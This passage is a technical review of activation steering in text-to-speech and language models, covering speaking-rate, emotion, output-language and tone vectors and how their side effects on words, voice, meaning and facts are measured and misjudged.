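The quality of the rate vector depends on the software that made the contrast pairs, and Verdini and colleagues also tested vectors made without it. In one test, they sorted ordinary recordings by speaking rate. The slow and fast groups contained different sentences, which weakened the contrast. The gap Δ in Qwen3-TTS fell from 1.85 to 0.31, and reaching a given speed took three to six times the strength. Naturalness dropped from 3.36 to 3.11 and similarity from 0.600 to 0.578. The vector still changed the speed, which is good evidence that the vector from stretched speech represents tempo and not some trace of the software.

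The other alternative was to derive the vector from speech by a system instructed to talk fast or slowly. This vector often captured pitch and mood as well as speed, much as a person told to hurry may also sound tense. Subtracting the directions for pitch and mood harmed the voice.

A third example comes from training rather than steering. LAION, a non-profit that releases open AI models and data, trained *moss-va-sft3-rate-lora*, a small set of extra weights meant to make a version of MOSS-TTS follow a speaking rate given in the prompt. The training data was 121,940 recordings, each with its speaking rate written into the prompt. But the prompt also fixed the text and the length of the recording, which together determine the rate, so the stated rate added no information and the model learned to ignore it. With the length held constant, it spoke at about 18 characters per second whether the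 prompt specified 14 or 26. For a second attempt, LAION recommends using the same text with audio time-stretched by different amounts, the method Verdini and colleagues used.

For an attribute such as emotion, Verdini and colleagues expect that researchers would have to fall back on natural or instructed speech. No software can turn a calm reading into an angry one without changing the speed, pitch or speaker, so a vector for anger has to come from people or models that sound angry, and other features of their speech change along with the anger.

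## Emotion and words in synthetic speech

For emotion, the closest substitute for time-stretching is a set of recordings of one actor saying the same sentence in different moods. Much of the work on steering emotion starts from such sets. As with speaking rate, the word error rate (WER) measures the words separately from the emotion. Emotion is harder to measure than speaking rate because its scores come from neural networks that learned to recognize it from human speech.

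### Vectors from acted recordings

*CoCoEmo* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) combined three public collections of acted speech (ESD, RAVDESS and CREMA-D), totalling 20,691 utterances. It paired happy, sad, angry and surprised recordings with neutral ones by the same speaker, using the same sentence where possible. The steering vector for each emotion is the difference between the two groups' means.

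Pairing removes most of the variation in wording and speaker, but pitch, loudness and tempo still change with the emotion. All three shifted in the speech CosyVoice2 produced when Wang and colleagues gave its first stage emotional voice samples instead of neutral ones. A vector for anger will therefore usually change the speaking rate too. This may not be a side effect, since talking faster may be part of sounding angry. The words and the speaker's identity are clearer off-target attributes, because any speaker can say any sentence angrily.

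Emotion vectors still pick up some of the speaker's identity. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) built emotion vectors for Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time, from the ten English speakers in ESD. The similarity between two emotions' vectors fell by about a third when the vectors were built from different speakers, so about a third of the original similarity had come from shared voices.

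The emotion vectors also overlap. An anger vector from five of the speakers had a cosine of 0.65 with the anger vector from the other five, and 0.60 with the surprise vector from those other five. When Moshi was steered towards anger or surprise, an emotion classifier most often classified the speech as happy. The WER on 720 fixed sentences rose from 24.3% to 32.2% for anger and to 71.5% for surprise. Random vectors of the same length gave between 21.3% and 28.7%, so vector length explains little of the increase. When Kuli removed half of the component that the emotion vectors shared, the classifier's score for anger rose from 0.18 to 0.29 and the WER fell to 22.6%. This change improved both efficacy and specificity for anger but worsened both for surprise.

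### When the words suggest a different emotion

Wang and colleagues steered two systems, CosyVoice2 and IndexTTS2. They added α times the steering vector at two or three layers, then rescaled the activation to its original length. In one test, they blended emotions, for example two parts happy to one part sad, and compared the blend with a random vector of the same size and with the vector for the dominant emotion alone. Both the blend and the dominant-emotion vector moved the speech towards the wanted emotions better than the random vector did, and the blend usually did best. They used these controls for the emotion scores but not for the WER, so unlike Kuli's controls, these don't show whether a random vector would also have left the words intact.

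A more demanding test uses sentences whose words suggest one emotion while the voice should express another, such as "I'm fine" in a frustrated tone. The sentences come from IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations. A text model estimated how pleasant and how excited the words of each sentence are, and human raters had judged the same qualities in the original voice. The mismatch is the distance between the model's estimates and the human ratings. If steering only amplified the emotion already in the text, its effect should shrink as the mismatch grows.

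In the table below, "emotion" is the probability that emotion2vec, a widely used emotion recogniser, assigns to the requested emotion, and "similarity" is speaker similarity.

| System | Control | Emotion, low mismatch | Emotion, high mismatch | WER (%), low | WER (%), high | Similarity, low | Similarity, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice2 | None | 0.394 | 0.197 | 7.34 | 9.18 | 0.878 | 0.896 |
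| | Written instruction | 0.649 | 0.436 | 2.47 | 4.01 | 0.872 | 0.887 |
| | Steering, α = 3 | 0.515 | 0.332 | 6.08 | 8.03 | 0.882 | 0.895 |
| | Steering, α = 6 | 0.638 | 0.504 | 7.00 | 8.74 | 0.879 | 0.892 |
| IndexTTS2 | None | 0.377 | 0.318 | 5.80 | 5.13 | 0.875 | 0.885 |
| | Built-in emotion setting | 0.671 | 0.667 | 5.60 | 5.75 | 0.846 | 0.877 |
| | Steering, α = 3 | 0.514 | 0.478 | 6.46 | 5.34 | 0.872 | 0.884 |
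| | Steering, α = 6 | 0.628 | 0.681 | 6.85 | 6.58 | 0.870 | 0.886 |

Steering adds more to the emotion score when the text strongly disagrees with the target emotion than when it agrees. At α = 6, the gains are 0.31 and 0.24 for CosyVoice2, and 0.36 and 0.25 for IndexTTS2. Speaker similarity changes by at most 0.005. The WER falls slightly in CosyVoice2 and rises by 1 to 1.5 percentage points in IndexTTS2 (2.6 points in a middle group of sentences). By these measures, emotion and words are close to separable even when they conflict.

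At low mismatch, giving CosyVoice2 a written instruction produces about the same emotion score as steering it at α = 6, but with a WER of 2.47% instead of 7.00%. Most of that gap can't be a side effect of steering, because the system already got 7.34% of its words wrong without steering. The instruction seems to fix errors that steering leaves in place. The gap still matters to someone choosing between the two methods.

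To choose which layers to steer, Wang and colleagues searched for settings that raised the WER by no more than 0.5 points over unsteered speech, then preferred those with stronger emotion. This reverses the matched-effect comparison by limiting the side effect and comparing efficacy. For the two layers they chose in CosyVoice2, α can be at most 4.5 under this limit, so the results at α = 6 lie outside it. On held-out acted recordings, α = 6 raised the WER of CosyVoice2 from 4.31% to 5.33%.

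### Word errors in three other methods

In CosyVoice2, a language model writes speech tokens and a flow-matching network then turns them into sound. CoCoEmo steers the first stage. In *EmoSteer-TTS*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2025) steer the second, and they apply the same method to F5-TTS and E2-TTS, which also generate speech by flow matching. At a steering strength of 2, the WER rose from 2.14% to 2.79% in F5-TTS and from 2.71% to 3.28% in E2-TTS. Speaker similarity fell from 0.66 to 0.64 in F5-TTS and from 0.64 to 0.59 in E2-TTS. Xie, Yang and colleagues warn that a strength of about 3 can make speech unintelligible.

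Wang and colleagues reproduced this method in CosyVoice2, which allows flow-matching and language-model steering to be compared at similar emotion scores. On CREMA-D, flow-matching steering at α = 2 gave an emotion score of 0.160 and language-model steering at α = 5 gave 0.149. The WERs were 0.79% and 0.78%, but speaker similarity was 0.807 with flow-matching steering and 0.870 with language-model steering, compared with 0.871 without steering.

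This is probably because the flow-matching module stores emotion and voice together. Wang, Bailey and Dang (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Composable Emotion Steering in Text-to-Speech Models*, trained probes to recognise emotion from the activations of each stage. In the flow-matching module, the best probe was right 89% of the time for speakers it had trained on and 62% for new ones. In the language model, the figures were 80% and 71%. Unlike the language model, the flow-matching module also receives a direct description of the speaker's voice, so steering it can easily disturb the voice.

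*EmoShift* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) learns the edit by training instead of averaging. For each emotion, it trains a matrix that computes a steering vector from the current activation, while the rest of the model, an earlier version of CosyVoice, stays frozen. At the strength used in training, emotion2vec recognised the intended emotion in 74.3% of recordings, up from 69.7%, and the WER rose from 7.4% to 7.9%. Tripling the strength raised recognition to 75.9% and the WER to 11.6%. The paper labels this setting "Best", although it raised the WER by more points than it raised recognition. The gain in recognition came entirely from sad and surprised speech, while happy speech fell back to its unsteered score.

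Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, trained an autoencoder with 4,096 features on IndexTTS2. They had the system read neutral sentences in a fixed voice with emotional and neutral style samples. For each emotion, they picked the six features whose activity differed most between the two kinds of sample, and steered by raising them. For happiness, this gave a slightly higher emotion score than a difference-of-means vector (0.885 against 0.879) and a lower word error rate (2.2% against 4.0%). For anger, the difference-of-means vector had the lower word error rate (0.1% against 0.3%).

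The six features' advantage looks larger under strong steering, with a WER of 0.57% versus 2.86% for the difference of means. But that test has no emotion scores, so the features may have preserved more words by changing the voice less.

### Emotion scores and human ears

Du and colleagues also steered with six features picked at random, and the automatic score was almost the same as with the selected features. For anger, similarity to real angry speech was 0.892 with the random features and 0.912 with the selected ones. For removing sadness, the scores were 0.939 and 0.941. Twenty listeners rated, from 0 to 5, how accurately the speech expressed the target emotion. They gave the random features 1.82 and the selected ones 3.22.

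Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain part of this in *The False Resonance*. The similarity score is the cosine between the vectors that emotion2vec computes for two recordings, and it lies between 0.92 and 0.98 for almost any pair. Even after correcting for this narrow range, they found that the score depends heavily on attributes other than emotion. They tested emotion2vec with a reference recording and two candidates, one with the same emotion but different words and one with the same words but a different emotion. On one collection, the original model picked the candidate with the same emotion 20% of the time and the large version picked it 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

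In steering tests, the target measure therefore depends partly on the words. The steered and unsteered versions of a sentence normally have the same words, so the wording gives neither an advantage, but this no longer holds once steering starts to garble one of them.

Emotion classifiers have trouble with synthetic voices too. In *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech*, Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained emotion2vec on human speech and tested it on acted sentences with seven emotions. It classified 99.6% of the human recordings correctly but only 15.3% of the synthetic versions, which is about chance. Annotators had already removed the synthetic clips whose emotion they couldn't hear.

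Comparing steered with unsteered output from the same system reduces this problem, because both are synthetic, but the problem still makes human ratings more important. In *EmoShift*, ten listeners rated the steered system's emotional expression at 3.96 out of 5, compared with 3.67 for the unsteered system. Listeners in *CoCoEmo* rated only naturalness, so its evidence that steering preserves the words is stronger than its evidence about the emotion.

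### A near-perfect score for unintelligible audio

LAION's *What is written in the activations* (2026) is a report of steering that failed. LAION worked with its own fine-tuned version of MOSS-TTS. For each of 40 emotions, it took the difference of means between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring recordings, after selecting for sound quality but without pairing sentences or speakers. The edit was

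h′ = h + α‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

so α = 0.5 adds a push half as long as the activation itself. LAION also built a "quality" vector from recordings that automatic scorers had rated as more or less genuine, and as more or less natural in their sighs, laughs and other wordless sounds. The WER here is a fraction, so 0.094 means 9.4%. The emotion score is a percentile, where higher means more of the requested emotion.

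| Vector | α | WER | Error in length (seconds) | Emotion percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.094 | 0.01 | 0.458 |
| Emotion | 0.5 | 1.139 | 0.27 | 0.422 |
| Emotion | 1.0 | 1.082 | 1.27 | 0.362 |
| Emotion | 2.0 | 0.989 | 7.66 | 0.391 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.949 | 0.00 | 0.369 |
| Random | 1.0 | 2.065 | 0.04 | 0.398 |
| Quality | 2.0 | 1.030 | 13.76 | 0.548 |

The smallest strength LAION tried made the words unrecognisable, and so did steering in the opposite direction. A silent recording has a WER of exactly 1, but the WER can go higher because inserted words count as errors. If the recogniser writes down twelve unrelated words for a ten-word script, the WER is 1.2.

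Once the recogniser gets hardly any words right, the WER mostly reflects how many wrong words it adds. The drop from 1.139 to 0.989 as α rises is therefore not evidence that the speech becomes more intelligible. LAION reads the random vector's WER of 2.065 as evidence that the emotion vector does less damage than a random one at α = 1, but this is doubtful for the same reason.

Steering with the quality vector at α = 2 produced the highest emotion percentile in the experiment. It also scored a perfect 1.000 for genuineness and for wordless sounds, although the audio was unintelligible and nearly 14 seconds off its intended length. The raw scores were 1.31 out of 6 for genuineness and 1.97 out of 10 for wordless sounds. LAION's reward formula converts raw scores to percentiles based on a collection of real speech, and it returned the maximum for sounds unlike anything in that collection. Steering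 away from quality, at α = −1, also scored 1.000 on both measures.

LAION offers several explanations for the collapse, including that the sound codes the model generates are easily disrupted, and that the vectors came from a model following real recordings but were applied while it generated speech on its own. Both problems would also have affected the rate steering by Verdini and colleagues, who took their vectors from recordings in the same way and kept MOSS-TTS intelligible at moderate strengths. Steering strength seems a likelier cause. Kuli's strongest steering was 30% of a typical activation's length, and Moshi already lost many of its words at that level. LAION tested no strengths between 0 and 0.5, so a usable range may exist there. Its vectors may also be poor, since they point strongly away from the quality vector (a cosine of −0.75 at layer 20). Removing that component did not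 help, but LAION tested the corrected vector only at strengths of 1 and above.

### When an emotion score should be thrown out

An emotion scorer returns a number for any sound, including noise, but that number describes the emotion of speech only if the sound contains speech. When the WER shows that the words are gone, the emotion score should be treated as invalid. The WER is still a valid result, because it shows that the method broke the output at that strength.

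Ranking methods by emotion score can put such settings first, even when the WER is reported alongside. In a milder example, Wang and colleagues steered both stages of CosyVoice2 at once. At the highest strength, the emotion score on IEMOCAP reached 0.300, better than any setting in that comparison that steered only the language model, but the WER rose from 6.7% to 20.9%.

A small rise in WER is no reason to discard a result. IndexTTS2's speech is still intelligible when its WER rises from 5.1% to 6.6%, so its emotion score can be read as usual. When Moshi is steered towards surprise, 71.5% of its words are wrong, which makes its output a much weaker basis for saying which emotion it expressed. A researcher can set a WER limit before looking at the emotion scores, as Wang and colleagues did when choosing layers.

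Applying the limit to whole settings is safer than deleting individual recordings, because the recordings that remain can make the results look better than they are. Kuli had to exclude clips with less than 1.5 seconds of voiced sound, since emotion2vec classifies silence as sadness. With the words fixed, this removed 8.1% of the unsteered clips but at most 1.4% of the steered ones, which steering had made longer. The two averages therefore came from slightly different sets of sentences. Comparing only the sentences that pass in both conditions would fix this.

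## Output language and meaning

People rarely disagree about whether a paragraph is in Danish, though they may disagree about whether a voice sounds angry. When steering is meant to change the language a model answers in, a small classifier can measure efficacy from a few sentences of output. Meaning is a convenient off-target attribute because people can give any answer in any language, and most questions have the same right answer in every language. Translation is roughly analogous to time-stretching for speaking rate, since a good translator changes the language and keeps the meaning. Output language is therefore a natural first test for a new measure of side effects, before anyone relies on that measure for sycophancy.

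Some questions, such as those about speed limits or voting ages, have different correct answers in different countries. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages and used a language model to sort them by how much the answer depends on place. If a model gives a different voting age after steering has switched it from English to Portuguese, it may only be answering for a different country. Questions about mathematics or physics avoid this problem.

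### Thirty-two languages and eight methods

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for steering output language. It has 70 open-ended questions, such as a request to explain the basics of quantum computing, each in 32 languages, for a total of 2,240 prompts. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the English originals. For each target language, the model receives all the prompts and should always answer in the target language.

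A classifier called FastText identifies the language of each answer. The share of answers in the target language is the language score, L. A judge model, Qwen3-8B, rates each answer 0 if it is unrelated or gibberish, 1 if it is partly relevant and 2 if it is clearly relevant and coherent. The average rating divided by 2 is the relevance score, R. The instructions tell the judge to ignore which language the answer is in. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two:

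S = 2LR / (L + R)

The researchers tested two kinds of prompt and six steering methods. One prompt adds an English instruction such as "Respond in German" to the question, and the other gives the instruction in the target language. Four of the steering methods add a vector to the activations. The first uses a difference of means as the vector, and the second uses the weights of a probe. The third uses linear discriminant analysis (LDA) to find the direction that best separates two groups, and the fourth uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which data varies most. The fifth method takes the difference of means between the features of a sparse autoencoder and adds back whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The sixth, LAPE, finds neurons that are active mainly in one language and sets those of the target language to their usual level.

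The table gives average scores, as percentages, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and for Aya-Expanse-8B, a model designed for multilingual use.

| Method | Llama: language | Llama: relevance | Llama: combined | Aya: language | Aya: relevance | Aya: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt in English | 54.8 | 88.5 | 67.7 | 94.7 | 87.5 | 90.2 |
| Prompt in target language | 53.5 | 90.4 | 67.3 | 90.6 | 92.4 | 88.9 |
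| Difference of means | 83.5 | 85.5 | 84.5 | 80.7 | 92.1 | 83.1 |
| LAPE neurons | 80.2 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 91.3 | 82.1 | 84.2 |
| Probe | 34.0 | 85.2 | 48.6 | 8.6 | 93.8 | 15.0 |
| Autoencoder | 29.5 | 74.3 | 42.3 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| LDA | 13.9 | 79.3 | 23.6 | 7.0 | 94.3 | 11.1 |
| PCA | 48.6 | 8.9 | 15.1 | 3.7 | 94.3 | 7.1 |

In Llama, the difference of means does best, with a combined score above 90 for 19 of the 32 languages. In Aya, both prompts beat every steering method, and the difference of means comes fourth.

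Much of steering's lead over prompting in Llama comes from prompts that had almost no effect. When the researchers added "Respond in English" to each question, only 3.7% of Llama's answers were in English, barely more than the 3.1% of questions that were already in English. The same instruction produced English answers 89.1% of the time in Aya. The researchers also chose the layer and strength of each steering method from a range of settings, but tried only two prompts.

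### The same score for opposite failures

When PCA steers Llama towards Danish, 85.5% of the answers are in Danish and the relevance score is 9.7. When LDA steers it towards Japanese, 9.4% of the answers are in Japanese and the relevance score is 82.1. PCA mostly produces Danish nonsense, while LDA mostly produces sensible answers in the wrong language. Their combined scores, which are harmonic means, are 17.4 and 16.9. Both are rightly low because both methods failed, but the scores don't distinguish a method with a severe side effect from one with hardly any effect.

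A high relevance score can also mean that steering had no effect. In Aya, PCA and LDA have the highest relevance, 94.3, because they rarely change the output language, so the judge is mostly rating ordinary answers in the language of the question. Relevance measures specificity only among answers that switched language, but *CLaS-Bench* averages it over all answers.

### An axis between two languages

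PCA does much better in Srivastav's *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) than in *CLaS-Bench*, probably because of the data used. *CLaS-Bench* ran PCA on text in the target language alone, so for Danish it found the main ways Danish texts differ from one another. Srivastav ran it on two languages together and kept the component that separates them.

The procedure starts from 10,000 to 20,000 pairs of parallel sentences from United Nations documents. The model reads each sentence, and Srivastav records the activation at its last token, at every layer. PCA reduces these activations to 150 components per layer. As the axis, Srivastav keeps the component with the largest Cohen's d between the two languages, which is nearly the same quantity as the d′ that Hundia and colleagues used to choose layers. The edit is additive:

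h′ = h + αΔd

Here d is the axis, with length 1, and Δ is the average distance between the two languages along it. At α = 1, the edit moves an activation by the typical distance between an English sentence and its Chinese translation.

Srivastav tested seven models from four families, with about 1 to 27 billion parameters, and generated about 1.32 million outputs. In Qwen3.5-2B, which has 24 layers, steering from English to Chinese works best at layers 17 to 23. At layer 18 with α = 5, 99.4% of the characters are Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random edit of the same size. The useful layers differ between models and language pairs. In the same model, steering from English to Spanish works at layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21. In every model where all layers were tested, strong steering in roughly the last quarter of the network makes the output repetitive or otherwise unstable.

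Srivastav also compared the axis with a difference of means, using edits of equal size in Qwen3.5-2B. The axis switched the output from English to Chinese in 24.5% of cases, and the difference of means did so in 11.2%. From Chinese to English, the figures were 47.5% and 25.2%. Because the comparison matched the size of the edits rather than their effect, it doesn't show which method would do less damage for the same amount of Chinese.

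Steering towards English was easier than steering away from it in all eight model and language combinations that allowed the comparison. In Qwen3.5-9B, 83% of the outputs steered from Chinese to English were successful and not repetitive, compared with 7% in the other direction. The measure may exaggerate this difference because it counts Chinese characters, so text with hardly any of them counts as English, even if it is French or random letters. But the difference also appears between English and Spanish, where a language classifier scored the outputs, so at least part of it is real.

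### The meaning of eighteen answers

The prompts in these experiments are sentences from a translation benchmark. Most are statements, which a model can reasonably respond to in many ways, so Srivastav used the model's own unsteered response as the reference. A judge model compared 800 pairs of responses without knowing which was steered, and rated how well the meaning was preserved on a scale from 0 to 4.

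The most favourable result comes from 18 responses by Qwen3.5-2B, steered from Chinese to English, that had already passed the checks for switching language without becoming repetitive. Of these, 14 (77.8%) scored at least 3, 13 (72.2%) kept the facts and 2 (11.1%) contradicted the unsteered response. With so few responses, a standard 95% interval around 77.8% runs from about 55% to 91%. Srivastav presents this group as one of the clearest successes, and reports that across the wider set of 800 pairs, strong or badly placed steering often changed the meaning along with the language.

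In one example, steering produced a fluent reply with a factual error. The prompt, in Chinese, was a news item about the Swedish Academy giving up on reaching Bob Dylan, who had won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature. Without steering, Qwen3.5-2B replied in Chinese that Dylan did win the prize but that the Academy never stopped trying to contact him. Steered at layer 18 with α = 2, it replied in English that he had never won the prize. A language classifier would count this reply as a complete success because it checks only whether the output is in English.

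BERTScore, an automatic measure, might miss the error too. It compares two texts using the vectors that a language model computes for their words. It averaged 0.864 across the steered responses, and its correlation with the judge's ratings was 0.67. Srivastav warns that responses can keep a high BERTScore while important facts change. Generation also stopped after 40 tokens, so a point that appears in only one response may have been cut off from the other.

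### Wrong answers and missing answers

Questions with a known right answer can be scored without a judge. Srivastav tried to make Qwen3.5-2B reason in Chinese about 200 English questions from ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. An answer is valid if it ends with a choice in the required format.

| Condition | Reasoning in Chinese | Valid answers | Right, of all 200 | Right, of valid answers |
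|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 200 | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Prompt | 70.5% | 198 | 85.5% | 86.4% |
| Moderate steering | 98.0% | 174 | 80.5% | 92.5% |
| Strong steering | 100% | 0 | 0% | undefined |

Moderate steering lowers accuracy by 11.5 percentage points. Most of this drop seems to come from answers in the wrong format, rather than from the model forgetting some of its science or being unable to apply it in Chinese. In 26 cases it gave no valid choice, and when it did choose, it was right as often as before. Format failures still matter to a user who needs an answer, but they would be easier to fix than lost knowledge.

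The 92.5% may be too high, because the 26 missing answers may belong to harder questions. Counting them all as wrong would give an accuracy of 80.5%, and counting them all as right would give 93.5%. The unsteered 92.0% lies inside that range, so the result is compatible with no loss of knowledge but doesn't prove it. It would help to compare both conditions on the same 174 questions, or to read the model's choice from the probabilities it assigns to the four options, which doesn't require a formatted answer. Under strong steering, the accuracy of 0% doesn't measure knowledge, because there are no answers to mark.

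Prompting shows the reverse pattern, with only two invalid answers but 27 wrong answers, compared with 13 wrong answers under moderate steering. However, the prompt produced Chinese reasoning in only 70.5% of cases, so the two methods did not change the language equally often. The difference in their overall accuracy is also not statistically significant (p = 0.132).

### Judges that mark languages differently

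Both studies use a language model to judge meaning. This measure is independent of the target attribute only if the judge rates equivalent text the same in every language. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, tested this with professional translations of the same questions and answers in 23 languages. Judge models rated them from 1 to 5, and the average ratings of the highest- and lowest-rated languages differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points. With Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family as the judge in *CLaS-Bench*, the difference was 0.71 points on one set of questions and 1.28 on another. Hindi and Hebrew tended to score high, and English, French and Italian low. In general, judges gave higher ratings to languages with less training data.

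Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, found the opposite preference. Given an English question and two answers in different languages, most judges favoured the English answer whether or not it was right. Judges are also inconsistent across languages. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had five models grade answers known to be correct, in up to 20 or so parallel languages per task. A judge's agreement with itself across languages averaged about 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it was worst for languages with little training data. Since the direction of the bias depends on the set-up, researchers can't correct for it by assuming that judges always score a language such as Swahili too high or always too low.

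In *CLaS-Bench*, the bias matters most for comparisons between languages. The same lenient judge scores any two methods that both produce Hindi, so their ranking is fairly reliable. A higher relevance score for Hindi than for French is weaker evidence that steering does less harm in Hindi. Native speakers checked the questions but not the judge's ratings, and the benchmark relies on a single judge. Unchecked ratings and single judges are both common, according to *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of 33 papers that use model judges in languages other than English.

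When steering switched the language, Srivastav's judge compared responses in two different languages. Srivastav shuffled their order and hid which was steered, but the judge could probably still identify the steered response in those pairs, because it is usually the one that doesn't match the language of the prompt. The judge rated shared meaning, not which response was better, so a preference for English may have had little effect on those ratings. It could more easily affect the separate fluency ratings.

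Subtracting each language's average bias is a partial remedy. Zhou, Resck and colleagues compared how many answers pass a fixed threshold in each language, and found that the subtraction reduced the differences by 60.9% on average. But it requires knowing which language a text is in, and a standard tool labelled 44% of their mixed English-Hindi prompts as English. Weak steering often produces text that mixes languages. In one example from *CLaS-Bench*, a probe vector meant to turn Spanish into German yielded "Existen varios Methodos efectivos".

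### Steering damage or a weak language

Even with a perfect judge, a model might answer poorly in Swahili because it is poor at Swahili. Romanou and colleagues put the same questions to models in the original language and in English translation. On questions whose answers don't depend on region, Llama-3.1-8B got 37.5% right in the original languages and 53.8% in English, and Aya-Expanse-8B got 39.8% and 56.3%. Guessing gives 25%. These are the two models in *CLaS-Bench*, tested here without steering. Qwen3-8B, the judge, also did worse outside English, scoring 60.1% compared with 69.7%. The gap is small or reversed in the leading commercial models. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, scored 81.1% in the original languages and 75.5% in English. The confound is therefore largest in the small open models that researchers usually use to test steering.

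The weakness affects reading as well as writing. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) changed only the language of a passage and had five models answer the same questions about it in English. Scores were about 17% lower when the passage was in another language than when it was in English. Because the answers were in English, difficulty in writing another language can't explain the drop. A steered model that answers a Swahili question in Danish could go wrong because it misread the Swahili, because its Danish is weak, or because of the steering edit.

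Some errors may reflect variation between a model's answers rather than missing knowledge. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) points out that when a model is less confident in a language, its answers may still centre on the right one but vary more. In the paper's example, Gemini 2.5 Flash gives the founding year of an Indian organisation correctly in Hindi but often gets it wrong in Hebrew. A single answer per question can't distinguish this variation from a consistent error, so evaluators would need to sample several answers, with and without steering.

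The remedy for the confound is a baseline in the target language. Comparing a steered Swahili answer with an unsteered English one mixes the effect of steering with the model's weakness in Swahili. It is better to compare it with an unsteered Swahili answer to the same question, rated by the same judge, which also largely cancels out the judge's bias towards Swahili. To find out whether steering made Qwen3.5-2B deny Dylan's prize, one would ask it to respond to the same news item in English without steering and check whether it still denies the prize.

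The prompts in *CLaS-Bench* are such a baseline, since they change the output language without editing activations. The table shows four target languages in Aya for which the English prompt and LAPE both produced the target language at least 98% of the time, so the comparison is close to matched-effect.

| Target language | Relevance, prompt | Relevance, LAPE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 95.8 | 94.1 | 1.7 |
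| Danish | 96.3 | 87.9 | 8.4 |
| Thai | 73.3 | 48.5 | 24.8 |
| Swahili | 48.0 | 14.2 | 33.8 |

With LAPE, Aya's Swahili answers score 74 points lower than its Danish ones, but 48 points of that gap are already there when the model is simply asked to answer in each language. Relative to this baseline, LAPE lowers the score by 8.4 points in Danish and 33.8 in Swahili. In these four languages, LAPE does more harm where the model is weaker, which could not be seen from the raw scores alone. The baseline is imperfect because an instruction can also affect the answer. With the instruction in Swahili, relevance was 60.9, but only 83.7% of the answers were in Swahili.

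With the difference of means, only 34.1% of answers were in Swahili, which probably explains why its relevance score of 77.5 was higher than the prompt's 48.0. If the other answers were as relevant as Aya's answers normally are, at about 94, they account for 62 of the 77.5 points. The Swahili answers would then have a relevance of about 46, close to the prompt's score. On this rough estimate, the difference of means did little damage to Aya's Swahili, and its main failing was that it seldom made Aya answer in Swahili.

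## Tone and facts in written answers

A change of tone can also change which facts an answer includes, though people often expect it to change only the wording. A cheerful writer tends to choose different facts from a gloomy one, and a cautious writer asserts less than a confident one. Whether tone and facts form a separable task therefore depends on the tone and the question.

### Factual questions and open ones

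An early experiment seemed to show that steering a model's style leaves facts intact. Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, steered Alpaca-7B, a small model trained to follow instructions, towards sentiments, emotions and Shakespearean English. Each steering vector was the difference between the model's mean activations on texts in one style and on texts in the others. They added the vector at layers 18 to 20 and tested 50 factual prompts, such as who painted the Mona Lisa, and 49 subjective ones, such as describing a piece of artwork. The sentiment and emotion scores changed clearly on the subjective prompts but hardly at all on the factual ones. Konen and colleagues concluded that steering could influence factual answers only marginally, and welcomed this.

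However, the experiment measured the tone of the answers and did not check whether they were correct. A painter's name expresses little feeling, so a sentiment scorer will rate it as neutral even if it is the wrong name. The target attribute barely changed on factual prompts, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens to facts when it does change.

On the subjective prompts, the content changed along with the tone. When asked for a holiday anecdote, the model described a family trip to the beach under positive steering, and racist abuse followed by a physical attack under negative steering. The vectors also carried over subject matter from their source texts. With the sentiment vectors, which came from restaurant reviews, the model described a typical family's day in 1980 as a series of wonderful meals. The topic of food should have cancelled out, because both the positive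 and negative texts were restaurant reviews, but happy customers may write more about the food than unhappy ones do. When Konen and colleagues steered towards Shakespeare, the model gave a definition of happiness in which the soul commends itself to the Lord, even though every Shakespearean example was paired with a modern translation.

### What 190 readers rated

A later study from the same institute, *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026), used human raters instead of automatic scorers. It applied the method to a version of Llama 3 8B, this time at every layer, with 19 prompts, six emotions and eight steering strengths from 0 to 0.35. The 190 raters were native English speakers who had passed a short test of recognising emotion in text. For each prompt, ten of them read all 48 texts and rated each text from 0 to 7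 for every emotion and for comprehensibility.

| Steered towards | Rating | Strength 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Anger | 0.91 | 1.63 | 2.95 | 3.10 |
| | Comprehensibility | 5.91 | 5.66 | 5.16 | 4.10 |
| Disgust | Disgust | 0.75 | 1.98 | 4.54 | 4.86 |
| | Comprehensibility | 5.83 | 5.70 | 4.66 | 2.77 |
| Fear | Fear | 0.85 | 2.17 | 4.03 | 4.80 |
| | Comprehensibility | 5.79 | 5.69 | 5.22 | 4.11 |

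Joy and sadness also rose, but surprise did not (1.47 without steering and 1.18 at the highest strength). Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of about 0.15, which keeps the texts easy to understand, but the emotion is still faint there, with disgust at 1.98 out of 7. Raising the strength from 0.15 to 0.35 makes the emotion strong but lowers comprehensibility by almost three points.

The emotions also overlapped. Steering towards anger at a strength of 0.25 raised the rating for disgust from 0.70 to 2.57, nearly as high as the rating for anger itself. An automatic classifier separated the two even less well, scoring the angriest texts mainly as disgusted. As with the acted voices, it is hard to say whether this is a side effect of steering or a normal feature of angry text.

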